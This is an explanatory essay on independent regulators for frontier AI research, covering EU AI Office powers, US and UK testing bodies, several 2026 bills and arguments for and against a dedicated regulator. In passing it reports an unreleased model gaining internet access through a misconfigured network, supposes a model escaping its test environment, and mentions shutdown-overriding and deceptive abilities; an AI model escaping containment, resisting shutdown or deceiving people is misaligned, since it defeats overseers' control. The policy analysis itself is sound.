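# Independent expert regulatory bodies for AI research: arguments for and against

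## Kinds of expert body and kinds of independence

An independent expert regulator for AI research would be a public body with specialist staff and legal powers to oversee how companies and laboratories build and test the most capable AI models. Medicines, civil aviation and nuclear power have had regulators of roughly this sort for decades, but AI research has mostly gone without one. A few companies, chiefly American and Chinese, train the frontier models (those at or near the highest level of general ability at the time). Until recently, each company decided for itself what to build, what to test for and when to release. Governments began setting up specialist bodies in 2023, when Britain and the United States each founded an AI safety institute. The European Union followed with a law, the AI Act, and an office to enforce it.

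Governments worry about large harms from AI. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. People who accept the whole list still disagree about what kind of body should act on it. Some of the disagreement is about words, because "oversight" and "independent experts" can describe very different arrangements.

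### What each kind of body may do

An independent regulator is a public body that has legal powers over an industry and makes decisions that neither politicians nor the industry can dictate. An advisory body is a group of experts that reports findings or recommendations but cannot compel anyone to act. The EU now has an advisory body for AI, a Scientific Panel of 60 independent specialists.

An evaluator tests AI models for dangerous abilities or behaviour. An external auditor is an outside organisation that checks whether a company did what a written standard or the company's own policy requires. People often confuse the two. An evaluator might report that a model can break into a bank's software, while an auditor might report that the developer released the model without running the hacking test that its own safety policy promised. Either finding can be true without the other. For example,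 a company can follow its policy fully and still release a dangerous model because the policy was weak.

A self-regulatory organisation writes and enforces rules for the industry that funds it, under a public agency's supervision. The usual model is FINRA, which oversees stockbrokers in the United States. Brokerage firms fund it, it can fine or expel them, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it.

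The powers of these bodies, roughly from weakest to strongest, are to advise, test, demand information, write rules, block and fine. Each leaves a company less room to refuse than the one before, though the order is debatable and some bodies have stronger powers without all the weaker ones.

Advisory bodies have the least power because a minister or a company can ignore their advice, but that advice can still lead to action. Under the AI Act, the Scientific Panel may send the AI Office a "qualified alert" about a model, which gives the office grounds to investigate. The Commission may also appoint panel members to carry out the tests, which changes their role from adviser to evaluator.

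A testing body's independence depends heavily on whether developers can refuse to be tested. The American testing centre, part of the federal standards agency NIST, was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in October 2026. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it works through voluntary agreements with developers and concentrates on cyber, biological and chemical risks. It needs no agreement to test a model whose weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone can download. In 2026 it assessed GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, on this basis.

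European law gives the developer much less choice. Under *Article 92* of the AI Act, as published online by the European Commission, the AI Office may test a general-purpose model (one that can do many different tasks) to check compliance when the developer's documents don't settle the question, or to investigate a Europe-wide risk. It may request access through the interface that outside software uses to query the model, or by other technical means, including source code. The request must state its legal basis, its purpose, a deadline and the fine for refusing. Model access, meaning what an outside tester may see and use, ranges from ordinary queries to a model's internals and training records, and tests that use only a small part of that range can miss a lot.

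*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) treats a seemingly more modest power, the power to demand information, as the foundation of the European scheme, because officials who lack reliable information about a model cannot judge whether its developer is meeting its duties. The office also used this power early. It made its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. A government can also have this power without the stronger ones. Japan's 2025 AI law relies on guidance, information requests and public disclosure and sets no penalties for private companies, according to *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026).

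Voluntary guidance can describe a practice in more detail than a statute does and still carry no penalty for a company that ignores it, as Prabhakar and colleagues point out. NIST writes such guidance. In the EU, the legislature passed the AI Act, the Commission fills in procedures such as how an evaluation should run, and a voluntary Code of Practice tells developers how they might comply. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the code. Companies that don't sign can expect more information requests, Christoph notes, so the legal powers behind the code give it some force.

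Blocking means keeping a model off the market or removing it. *Article 93*, in the same Commission edition, allows the Commission to "request" that a developer reduce a risk, restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. This power is weaker than licensing, which requires a regulator's permission before an activity begins or a product is released. A developer in the EU doesn't need a permit to train or release a general-purpose model. It must notify the Commission if it is developing one of the most advanced models, and the Commission may intervene later.

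Under *Article 101*, the Commission may fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the rules, withholding or falsifying information, refusing access for a test or ignoring a requested measure. Christoph calculates that 3% would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent. The article in force applies this ceiling to every case, although Christoph gives a lower one, 1% or €7.5 million, for refusing information or access. The developer has a right to a hearing before being fined, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

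A regulator may hold formal powers but try informal methods first. The European Commission describes informal "technical compliance dialogues" with developers as its first choice, and keeps its formal powers for cases where those dialogues fail.

### Independent of whom?

Independence from politicians means that ministers cannot tell a body what to decide in a particular case, or dismiss its head over a decision they dislike. The standard legal device is removal protection, which allows an official to be dismissed only for stated causes such as neglect of duty. Independence from industry means that the companies under oversight do not choose the staff, sit on the board or otherwise steer decisions. The typical failure is regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. Independence in funding depends on who can cut off the money. A body funded by an annual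 government budget has to keep the government content. Industry fees reduce that dependence, but they make the body dependent on the companies if the companies can withhold them.

Spain's AI agency, AESIA, which opened in 2024, has only one of these kinds of independence. It can inspect, verify and sanction. It is formally independent of industry, since no AI company has a reserved seat on its governing council and its start-up money came from the state budget. It is not independent of politicians. Its president is whoever heads the government's department for digitalisation and AI, and the ministries of economy, finance and industry have seats on the council alongside the agency's director and one outside expert. The government that fills those seats also drafts the budget, so the agency lacks independence in funding too.

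The Spanish structure is in some tension with *Article 70* of the AI Act, in the Commission's edition, which requires national authorities to use their powers "independently, impartially and without bias". It may well be lawful, since the article governs how authorities use their powers and leaves much of their organisation to each country. But a duty to act impartially protects an agency's director less than a rule that keeps ministers off the council.

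The EU AI Office has a related weakness because it is hardly a separate body in law. The definition that accompanies *Article 75* makes it a "function" of the European Commission, and any reference to the office in the AI Act counts as a reference to the Commission. The commissioners are political appointees, and they hold the power to fine. EU treaties forbid them to take instructions from national governments, so the office is more independent of those governments than of the Commission's political leadership.

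CAISSI, the US testing centre, is even closer to the government. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to the president's science and cyber officials. The centre also has a duty to promote the industry whose models it tests. NIST calls it industry's "primary point of contact" in the government and tasks it with protecting American technology from burdensome foreign regulation.

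An evaluator's independence depends partly on its place on the ladder of powers. Without a legal right of entry, it relies on the companies it tests for access, even if public money pays its staff. If it publishes something harsh, a company may delay the next invitation or offer less access. A legal power to demand access might remove that dependence.

### What counts as research

"AI research" here means work that is done whether or not anyone buys the result. The largest item is the training run, the weeks or months of computation that produce a model. Research also includes smaller experiments with new methods, tests of what a model can do, use of a model by a company's own staff before outsiders have access, and publication of papers and model weights. Releasing weights for free is a borderline case because it gives everyone a working model without a sale.

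Most regulation applies to the sale of a product. Medicines and cars do most of their damage once customers have them, so a check before sale catches most of the danger. A central question in the debate is whether the same is true of AI. If a model can cause serious harm during training, testing or internal use, a regulator that waits for a product will act too late to prevent that harm.

Existing rules cover research only in part. Under the EU's AI Act, the duty to notify begins during development, and Article 92 lets officials ask about a developer's internal testing and safeguards. But the power to withdraw a model concerns its availability on the market, and the Act exempts some research altogether. In the United States, NIST has issued guidance on handling incidents during training and evaluation, which suggests that officials there take the risk before release seriously. Companies may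 disregard this guidance.

### The bodies that exist

The table is current as of December 2026. A body's highest rung is the strongest power it has by law, whether or not it has used that power.

| Body | Where it sits | What it may do | Highest rung |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | European Commission | Demand information, test models by right, require changes or withdrawal, and fine developers of general-purpose models | Fine |
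| UK AI Security Institute | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Test models by agreement with developers, publish findings, advise the government | Test |
| US CAISSI (until October 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation) | NIST, in the Department of Commerce | Test models, by agreement where access requires it; write voluntary guidelines | Test |
| AESIA (Spain) | Ministry of Digital Transformation | Inspect and sanction, for AI systems outside the AI Office's remit | Fine |

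None of the four is a fully independent regulator. The British and American bodies lack regulatory powers, and the European and Spanish ones answer to political leaders. The American body lacks these powers by design. ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quotes the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, as saying of AI models in 2025 that "we're not going to regulate it". The centre also had no firm basis in statute when a House committee advanced a bill in June 2026 to write it into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Britain has no general AI regulator either, and relies on sector regulators.

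The European bodies divide the work according to whether the same company built both the AI model and the system that uses it. The AI Office oversees a chatbot that a company runs on its own general-purpose model, while national authorities would normally oversee a shopping assistant that a Spanish retailer builds on another company's model. Developers of frontier models therefore deal mainly with the AI Office, and AESIA, although it can impose penalties, has little say over frontier research.

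Regulators also need time before they can use their legal powers in practice. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, cites delays in setting up national governance among the reasons for the change. Countries generally seem to find it easier to set up a body than to make it work. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) compared public information on 24 countries and found most of them relatively well prepared in institutions and organisation but weaker in evaluation, verification and accountability. Fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses.

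### Four positions

There are four positions on what, if anything, should be added to these arrangements. Supporters of a public regulator want an independent body with legal powers over frontier developers, up to the power to stop a training run or a release. Opponents of a dedicated regulator would leave AI to the courts, general law and the agencies that already oversee particular industries, because they think a special body would do more harm than good. A third camp wants expert bodies that test, report and recommend, but would leave every binding decision to elected governments. Advocates of independent audit and open correction would rely on outside auditors and a public correction process, in which outsiders report an error, someone must respond, and the record is amended.

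## The case for a public regulator with legal powers

Supporters of a public regulator make five main arguments. Some justify only a duty to disclose information or accept testing, while others, if they hold, justify a power to stop a release. Bills in the US Congress divide in much the same way.

### The arguments

A company that releases a dangerous model doesn't bear most of the damage. If criminals use the model to shut down a hospital's computers, the hospital and its patients are harmed, though they may never have bought anything from the company. The company decides how much to test a model by weighing the cost against its own likely losses, so it will probably test less than the patients would want. Supporters of a regulator conclude that someone who answers to the public should have power over that decision before the model is released.

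Lawsuits might correct the same problem without a regulator. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes a House Democrat's draft bill that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers. The case for a regulator therefore also depends on the worst harms being too large for any company to pay for, since lawsuits might be enough for smaller ones. Suppose an accident would cause $5 trillion of damage and the developer is worth $500 billion. Even if the courts never made a mistake, the company could lose at most a tenth of what it destroyed, so its financial reason to be careful would be far too weak.

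Supporters also point out that only the company that builds a model knows it well. The company has the training records, internal test results and logs of what the model did when employees used it. Outsiders mostly see what the company publishes, and it has a commercial reason to publish good news. In September 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2026), wrote to the Senate's leaders together with Consumer Reports, Common Cause and other organisations. The signatories complained that AI companies had not been fully open about incidents in which the companies lost control of unreleased models, and that neither the public nor lawmakers could tell whether companies were keeping their own safety commitments. If they are right, nobody outside can judge a release without information that the company holds. This argument supports a right to demand information, but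 it doesn't by itself support a power to block anything.

Companies voluntarily let outsiders test their models, but they can stop when access becomes inconvenient. Under Executive Order 14409, the White House's voluntary framework, a company may submit a model for cybersecurity testing up to 30 days before its planned release, according to the law firm King & Spalding. A company that is in a hurry, or has an embarrassing model, may submit it late or not at all. The signatories of the September letter wrote that voluntary commitments reach "only as far as tech companies will allow them to". Supporters conclude that access should be a legal duty, because only a law can punish refusal. The British and American institutes have already tested many models by agreement, so the argument depends on cases in which a company would prefer to refuse.

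The argument from competition, unlike those about information and access, supports giving a regulator the power to make companies wait. Suppose two companies would each like to spend three more months on testing if the other did too. A company that waits alone loses customers and investors, and its rival still releases a hastily tested model. Both therefore release early, although both would have preferred a delay. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and one way out is a rule that binds both companies.

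Some heads of AI companies have described their position in similar terms. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, collects several of their statements. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause if he knew that other companies and countries were also pausing. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did. An American regulator could not ensure that other countries slow down, because it cannot bind a Chinese laboratory. The argument is therefore strong for competition between American companies but incomplete for competition between countries. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, has called for an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards", which would fill part of that gap.

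The remaining argument is that the public is more likely to trust an independent check. Passengers board aircraft they can't inspect partly because they believe someone with no stake in the airline has checked them. A company that judges its own model has a stake in the result, so even an honest and careful developer may fail to convince the public. On 29 September 2026, Senator Brian Schatz, a Democrat from Hawaii, asked on the Senate floor whether companies approaching the largest share sales in history would regulate themselves at the expense of profit. President Trump met technology executives at the White House the same day, and reporters asked him why the public should trust them to regulate themselves. "Because they're outstanding people," he replied, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). Trust is a weaker reason for a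 regulator than the others, because a body that reassured people without checking much would earn their trust without making them safer.

Events in 2026 added a more practical argument, that the government may intervene whether or not Congress creates a regulator. In August, Mark Warner, the Virginia Democrat who is vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, and four other Democratic senators demanded that the administration explain its treatment of new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. His office's *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026) calls the government's responses haphazard and its standards for judging national security risk opaque. A statute could at least set out in advance who decides and on what grounds. Developers who dislike regulation might still prefer that to finding out after announcing a release.

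### From law reviews to the Senate

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2016), the lawyer Matthew Scherer proposed an agency to define safety standards and certify AI systems. He compared agencies with legislatures and courts. Legislatures have the democratic authority to set goals, but few of their members understand the technology and they seldom have time to revisit a law. Courts examine a particular injury closely, but only after it has happened and someone has sued. Agencies can hire specialists and act before anyone is hurt.

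His scheme would still have let companies sell uncertified systems. Sellers of certified systems would have faced limited liability, while sellers of uncertified ones would have had to pay for any harm their systems caused, even if they had not been negligent. Companies would therefore have had a financial reason to seek certification, and the courts would have kept a large role.

In *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), Andrew Tutt argued that companies should need a regulator's approval before selling the most dangerous and least predictable algorithms, just as they need the Food and Drug Administration's approval to sell new medicines in the United States. He thought ordinary lawsuits would deal badly with such algorithms, since even experts might struggle to foresee a failure or work out afterwards who was to blame. The agency would regulate simpler algorithms more lightly, for instance by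 setting standards or requiring disclosure.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, brought licensing to national attention in May 2023, when he told a Senate subcommittee that the United States should create an agency to license AI work above a certain level of capability and revoke the licences of companies that broke safety standards. He also asked for independent audits and for tests of dangerous abilities, such as whether a model could copy itself. Two years later he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous. By September 2026 Altman was again at odds with the White House over its resistance to more oversight, as were Amodei and Elon Musk, according to Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. Support for more oversight may fall well short of support for licensing.

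### The proposals of 2025 and 2026

In *The AI Regulatory Commission*, Cass Sunstein (2026) proposes a general-purpose regulator in the form of a five-member commission. Sunstein, a law professor who once ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations, argues that a group deliberates better than a single head and brings in more perspectives. The commission would investigate, require regular reports from AI companies, write rules and impose civil penalties. It might have to publish a report on the dangers of AI within 90 days of its creation. Courts could review its rules and penalties, and Congress might require it to weigh costs against benefits.

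Sunstein would also let the commission issue emergency orders against imminent or catastrophic threats. He leaves open whether it should license companies and whether those companies should fund it, writing "This is not clear" after each idea. Emergency orders and licensing could both keep a dangerous model off the market. To issue an emergency order, the commission would need grounds for thinking there was a threat, whereas under licensing the company would have to satisfy the commission before going ahead. Sunstein favours independence from the president in principle but expects the Supreme Court to stand in the way, so he suggests that the president publicly promise not to dismiss members without cause, though nobody could enforce that promise.

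Several bills would require testing but would not create Sunstein's broader commission. In September 2025 Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, introduced a bill to make the Energy Department test the most powerful models for dangerous behaviour. According to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, the programme would start within 90 days of enactment, and companies that failed to comply would face fines of at least $1 million a day. In September 2026 Hawley again argued for mandatory testing before release, and the idea has some support in both parties.

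Sen. Mark Warner has put forward two bills, and the second is considerably tougher. The first, in July 2026, would have given the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a frontier model 21 days before release, but would have made incident reporting voluntary (Sen. Mark Warner's office, 2026). The second, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, would create an AI Safety Board inside the Commerce Department to set enforceable technical standards and security controls. Developers would have to give the board access at least 45 days before release and have safety plans in place. They would also have to report safety and security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if an incident posed an imminent threat to national security.

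On 29 September Warner asked the Senate to pass the second bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that fails if any senator objects (Belmore, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, 2026). Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, objected, though a single objection shows little about how a full vote would have gone. Cruz said the bill would give the board and the Commerce Department too much authority, and that he would prefer a role for "independent judges". He also wanted federal law to deal with the states' differing AI laws, and warned against legislating hastily. Warner said he would keep pushing the bill.

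Cruz has been working on a different bill on catastrophic risk with the Republican majority leader, John Thune, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat from Minnesota. Press reports earlier that month probably concern the same talks. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) describes a "duty of care", an obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm, and says the commerce secretary might be able to request proof that developers were meeting it. According to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), the negotiators also wanted a power to block unsafe models. In return, the draft would override state AI laws. ARI and its co-signatories oppose that trade because they want federal law to set a minimum that states may exceed.

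Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, reported disputes about how far the legislation should go, though she still considered the bill the most likely route to action that year. If the power to block went to the commerce secretary, the government would be regulating through a member of the president's cabinet rather than an independent regulator.

A narrower bill from Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company, in certain emergencies, to shut down a model that is already running, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). This power might limit the damage from a model on the company's own servers, but it would do much less about one whose weights thousands of people had already downloaded.

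The strictest bill comes from Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. After the pause, companies would have to submit plans to the department before developing a model and get its final approval before deploying the model publicly, as Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports. Altman described this kind of licensing in 2023. The department would also monitor frontier systems at every stage and supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as overriding a shutdown command. Individuals who broke the ban or the pause could face up to 20 years in prison.

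*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, defines superintelligence as a system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or one that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. How much the bill prohibits would depend on this definition. A strict reading of "a broad range of tasks" could extend the ban to models already on sale. The bill also prohibits systems with "precursor" abilities, which include deceiving humans. Some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have endorsed it. The head of the Alliance for Secure AI, one of the groups behind the September letter, praised the bill's sponsors but called for a "more measured approach".

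The new department would not be an independent regulator either, because it would be a cabinet-level agency, and presidents can normally dismiss the heads of those at will. A board of AI experts would give it independent scientific advice, but the department would make the decisions.

Khanna's planned Human Control Over AI Act would ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards existed and would add criminal penalties, according to Stan's *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (2026). The ban would apply to research itself, since a company can use a model to build a better one without selling anything.

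Britain already has a large public evaluator, the AI Security Institute. Chris Holmes, a Conservative member of the House of Lords, has introduced bills to create an AI Authority, which would coordinate existing regulators, look for gaps between them and accredit independent auditors. Another British proposal would set up a regulator for frontier AI and have the institute advise it from outside.

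One advantage of this separation is that engineers at an AI company may speak more freely to visiting scientists than to inspectors who can fine their employer. But the engineers may become more guarded once they know that the scientists pass their findings to a regulator.

### One model under Warner's bills

Suppose Warner's September bill is law and a company plans to release a new model on 15 April. The company must have a safety plan, and by 1 March it must give the AI Safety Board access to the model. The board then has 45 days to test the model and check whether the company has met its standards, and the public sees nothing during that time.

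Now suppose that on 20 March, during an internal test, the model escapes from its test environment and enters another company's server. The developer has 30 days to report this. If those days are counted from the incident, the report is due by 19 April, four days after the release. The board would hear sooner if its own testers noticed the problem. If the incident posed an imminent threat to national security, the report would be due by 23 March. The developer would presumably be the first to judge which deadline applied.

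Definitions of this sort are hard to settle. Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, but four years later a reportable "critical" incident still had no settled definition, as the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) pointed out in comments on another AI proposal.

The company would probably be allowed to go ahead on 15 April. The board could enforce its standards against a company that had broken them, but Roll Call's account of the bill doesn't mention any requirement for the board to approve a model before release. A model that met every standard and still worried the testers could therefore go on sale. The board might also run out of time. The Institute for Security and Technology raised this problem when commenting on a scheme in which the US testing centre must evaluate each model but cannot block it, and the developer may release the model if the centre misses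 its deadline. How much such a check restrains companies depends on whether the testers have enough staff and tools to keep up with every release.

Warner's July bill, the U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026), would give the company until 25 March to provide the NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center with access to the same model, including its weights and the software needed to run it. Testers could then, in principle, run the model on their own machines, where the company couldn't see the tests. The company would also have to enter the model in a federal registry before release.

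That bill also includes a board, but a less powerful one. It would sit inside NIST and work out which abilities make a model a serious risk. Five government bodies would choose some of its members, and the commerce secretary would add outside experts, including some affiliated with AI developers. Members could not vote on matters that would directly benefit them or their employers. The board would develop methods and best practices, while the NSA would receive the model.

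After testing, the NSA would send the company security guidance, which the company could ignore. King & Spalding calls this "a mandatory checkpoint without a formal licensing regime". The bill would punish companies only for failing to give access. If a company released the model without giving access, the director of NIST would notify the attorney general, who would have to give the company seven days to withdraw the model and hand it over. After that, the company would owe at least $100,000 a day while the model remained available. At the minimum rate, that comes to $36.5 million a year, whereas Alphabet's maximum fine under the EU's AI Act is more than €9 billion. A large developer might decide that an early release was worth the fine.

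Under the Sanders-Casar bill, the company would have had to file a plan before it began developing the model, and it could not release the model on 15 April without the department's approval. The difference would matter most if the tests were inconclusive. While officials were still unsure about the model, a company that had met its legal duties could release it under either of Warner's bills but would have to wait for approval under the Sanders-Casar bill.

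## The case against a dedicated AI regulator

Most opponents of a dedicated regulator accept that AI can do serious harm, but they doubt that a single public body with power over developers would reduce it. They raise five objections, and the replies to each differ. Some of the objections apply mainly to licensing, while others apply to any regulator, even one that only collects information.

### Dispersed knowledge

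In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that central planners can't run an economy well because the knowledge they need is scattered among millions of people, most of whom never report it. Critics of AI regulation make the same argument about the dangers of AI. Engineers, nurses, teachers and fraudsters each learn a little about what a model can do. The Reason Foundation's *An international AI regulatory agency would threaten free speech, politicize AI* points out that people will also use generative AI for purposes nobody can now imagine. A central body can write rules only against the dangers its staff foresee, which may not be the ones that turn out to matter.

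In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) describe what they consider an earlier false alarm. In 2010 the biologist Craig Venter announced a synthetic life form, and Congress held a hearing amid fears that amateurs would soon be making plagues at home. A later study found that most amateur biologists were still learning the basics. In 2023, MIT researchers reported that within an hour chatbots had named four possible pandemic viruses for students with no scientific training and described how people might obtain them. Guha and colleagues found much the same information on Wikipedia. They suggested that governments might do better to investigate the laboratories that make DNA to order.

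That comparison covered the chatbots of 2023, so it is weak evidence about current models. Koonin (2026), in *Regulating AI Development*, writes that AI is now lowering the expertise needed to develop a dangerous pathogen. He adds that AI may help people design sequences that existing checks on DNA orders would miss, which would weaken the alternative remedy too.

The best reply to the knowledge objection is that a regulator needn't know everything in advance if its rules make companies reveal what they know. The economist Roland Fryer, in *The Economics of Regulating AI*, assumes that regulators always lack some information and wants rules that draw it out of companies. One method is to offer a developer a choice between spending three months in official testing and then facing limited liability, or releasing at once and paying for all the harm its model causes. A developer that trusts its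 model will tend to release at once, while one with private doubts will tend to choose the testing, so officials learn something from the choice. Matthew Scherer's 2016 scheme, which offered a choice between certification and heavier liability, would have worked partly in this way. The method fails when a developer doesn't understand its own model. It is also weak against harms too large for any company to pay for.

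Compulsory disclosure is a simpler way to collect scattered knowledge. *Govern AI Like a Market, Not a Messiah* follows the example of the reports that American companies have had to file since the 1930s, which make private information public so that outsiders can check it. The knowledge objection is therefore strongest against a licensing body, which must decide beforehand what a safe AI model looks like. It is much weaker against a body that gathers information, although officials still need to know what to ask.

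### One mistake for everyone

Even a well-informed regulator will sometimes be wrong, and its mistakes bind every company. Suppose ten developers each choose their own safety tests and one chooses badly. The other nine will probably get different results, and someone may notice. If a regulator imposes the bad test on all ten, nobody has much reason to run the experiment that would expose it, and under licensing they may not be allowed to. Adam Thierer, a free-market critic of technology regulation, defends "permissionless innovation", under which people may try new things by default and the government must justify stopping them. Critics who share his view often cite nuclear power, which they say excessive regulation stopped.

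Some people who worry about human extinction share the concern. *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* includes a short fictional scene in which Alice, a safety researcher, wants to keep investigating a model that has passed the standard checks. Her manager reminds her that her team's job is to get models through the official standards. Everyone in the company knows those standards are obsolete because of a technique invented after Congress approved them. The scene shows how mandatory checks could displace better safety work, but not how often they would.

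Haste makes this kind of mistake more likely. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Rules for Robots* borrows a phrase from William Reilly, a former head of the US Environmental Protection Agency, who called hasty rulemaking "Ready! Fire! Aim!" It lists a federal AI agency and the licensing of advanced AI products as worrying proposals.

The argument for many separate experiments depends on companies' mistakes staying small enough for others to learn from. If one careless developer could cause a catastrophe, its mistake could harm everyone, just as a regulator's could. Legislators can also make a regulator's mistakes easier to correct, for instance by giving rules an expiry date or accepting several methods of testing. Guha and colleagues discuss "regulatory sandboxes", in which companies try out new products under a regulator's supervision before general release. The objection that a regulator's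 mistakes affect everyone applies to licensing and binding technical standards. A body that only tests models and publishes its findings can be wrong without stopping anyone else's work, though it may still take up developers' time.

### Incumbents and open models

A licence costs a small company proportionally more than a large one. Guha and colleagues point to medicines, where one study put the median cost of bringing a new product to market at $1.1 billion. Few start-ups could raise that much, though the figure includes research as well as approval and so overstates what regulation adds. Large developers may welcome an expensive licence because it keeps rivals out. Guha and colleagues suspect that this motive explains some of the industry's support for regulation, and it is one route to regulatory capture.

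Licensing is especially hard to apply to open models, whose weights anyone can download. Thousands of people may modify such a model, and it is unclear who would apply for the licence or be responsible for the changes. When Guha and colleagues wrote, one website for sharing models held more than 120,000 of them. They also argue that openness makes software safer because more people look for faults. A Google project that continuously scans open software has found more than 30,000 problems. *Preliminary Thoughts on AI Safety Regulation* (2024) credits open-source work with most of the recent progress in AI safety. It recommends rules that favour new entrants, since its author thinks the world is safer when control over AI is more widely spread. The essay opposes prior approval but supports independent audits of the leading laboratories.

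Legislators can exempt small developers, much as American securities law places lighter requirements on smaller companies. A company that spends $500 million on training a model can afford a $5 million application. But exemptions usually depend on how much computation went into training, and smaller models keep catching up with larger ones. A threshold high enough to exempt universities and start-ups will therefore miss some dangerous models. An exemption for small developers also does not help the developer of a frontier model who wants to release its weights. A licence that required the developer to be able to withdraw the model would in effect ban open release. Disclosure and registration requirements also weigh more heavily on small developers, but the competition objection is mainly about licensing.

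### Judging what models say

Testing a language model largely means reading its answers and deciding which are unacceptable. Critics fear that a body that does this will gradually come to judge opinions. The Reason Foundation article, which advises readers to "value expertise, but fear expert power", attacks a proposal by Gary Marcus and Anka Reuel for an international AI agency. The agency would have convened experts to fight misinformation and considered how governments might penalise its spread. A government that wanted to silence someone could then cite the agency as a neutral authority.

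Few of the current American proposals resemble that plan. A legislature could confine a regulator to weapons, hacking and loss of control, and forbid it to consider political content. An official who checks whether a model can break into a power station's computers does not need to read its output on immigration. The boundary is less clear for other risks, such as harmful manipulation, which is on the European Commission's list of large-scale dangers. Officials can hardly assess whether a model manipulates people without judging the messages it produces for them.

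In the United States, even rules that require AI companies to disclose information may face First Amendment objections. The AI Now Institute, a research group that favours stronger control of large technology companies, compares AI developers with social media platforms. Both decide what material to exclude and which requests to block, and courts may treat these decisions as protected editorial choices. The social media industry has challenged a Texas law on these grounds because it requires companies to disclose how they moderate posts. The Supreme Court returned the case to the lower courts in 2024 without settling the matter. AI Now warns that if the industry wins outright, legislators may find it harder to demand disclosures from AI companies. Lawyers at Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute argue that courts should be more lenient towards laws that require companies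 to state plain, uncontroversial facts about their services.

### Agencies that already exist

Guha and colleagues count at least eight American agencies that already regulate AI in some form. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved 950 medical devices that use AI by August 2024. Other agencies oversee its use in self-driving cars, consumer credit, housing, hiring, advertising claims, consumer products and stockbroking. A new "superregulator" would have to take over these powers or coordinate with the agencies that hold them, and it would know less about medicine than the FDA and less about lending than the financial regulators. Guha and colleagues add that earlier reorganisations of the US government have a discouraging record.

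In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) also prefers to apply existing laws to each industry's use of AI. He notes that some of the new things legislators want to ban would be hard to define. For example, some proposals would prohibit AI that improves itself, but a company might use one AI agent to tidy up its training software and another to design and select experiments. Lorica isn't sure which of these a ban would cover.

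These agencies' powers do not fully cover AI models before release. In September 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model exploited a badly configured network and gained limited access to the internet. The incident involved no patient, borrower or driver, and none of the eight agencies is specifically responsible for supervising training runs. Lorica is cautious about new rules but would support requiring laboratories to watch for unauthorised activity by their agents and report serious incidents. The redundancy objection therefore applies to any new regulator that covers uses of AI, whether or not it issues licences, but it is much weaker against a small body that oversees only the development of frontier models.

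### How the usual tools can miss

Guha and colleagues also examine the tools a regulator would use. Their title alludes to AI's "alignment problem", the difficulty of making a system pursue what people want, and they see two similar problems in regulation. In a regulatory mismatch, companies may obey a rule without reducing the harm that prompted it. In a value conflict, progress towards one goal obstructs another. To check an algorithm for racial bias, for instance, an agency needs data about race, which privacy rules discourage it from collecting. When the White House asked federal agencies to assess racial disparities, 21 of 25 cited problems with data.

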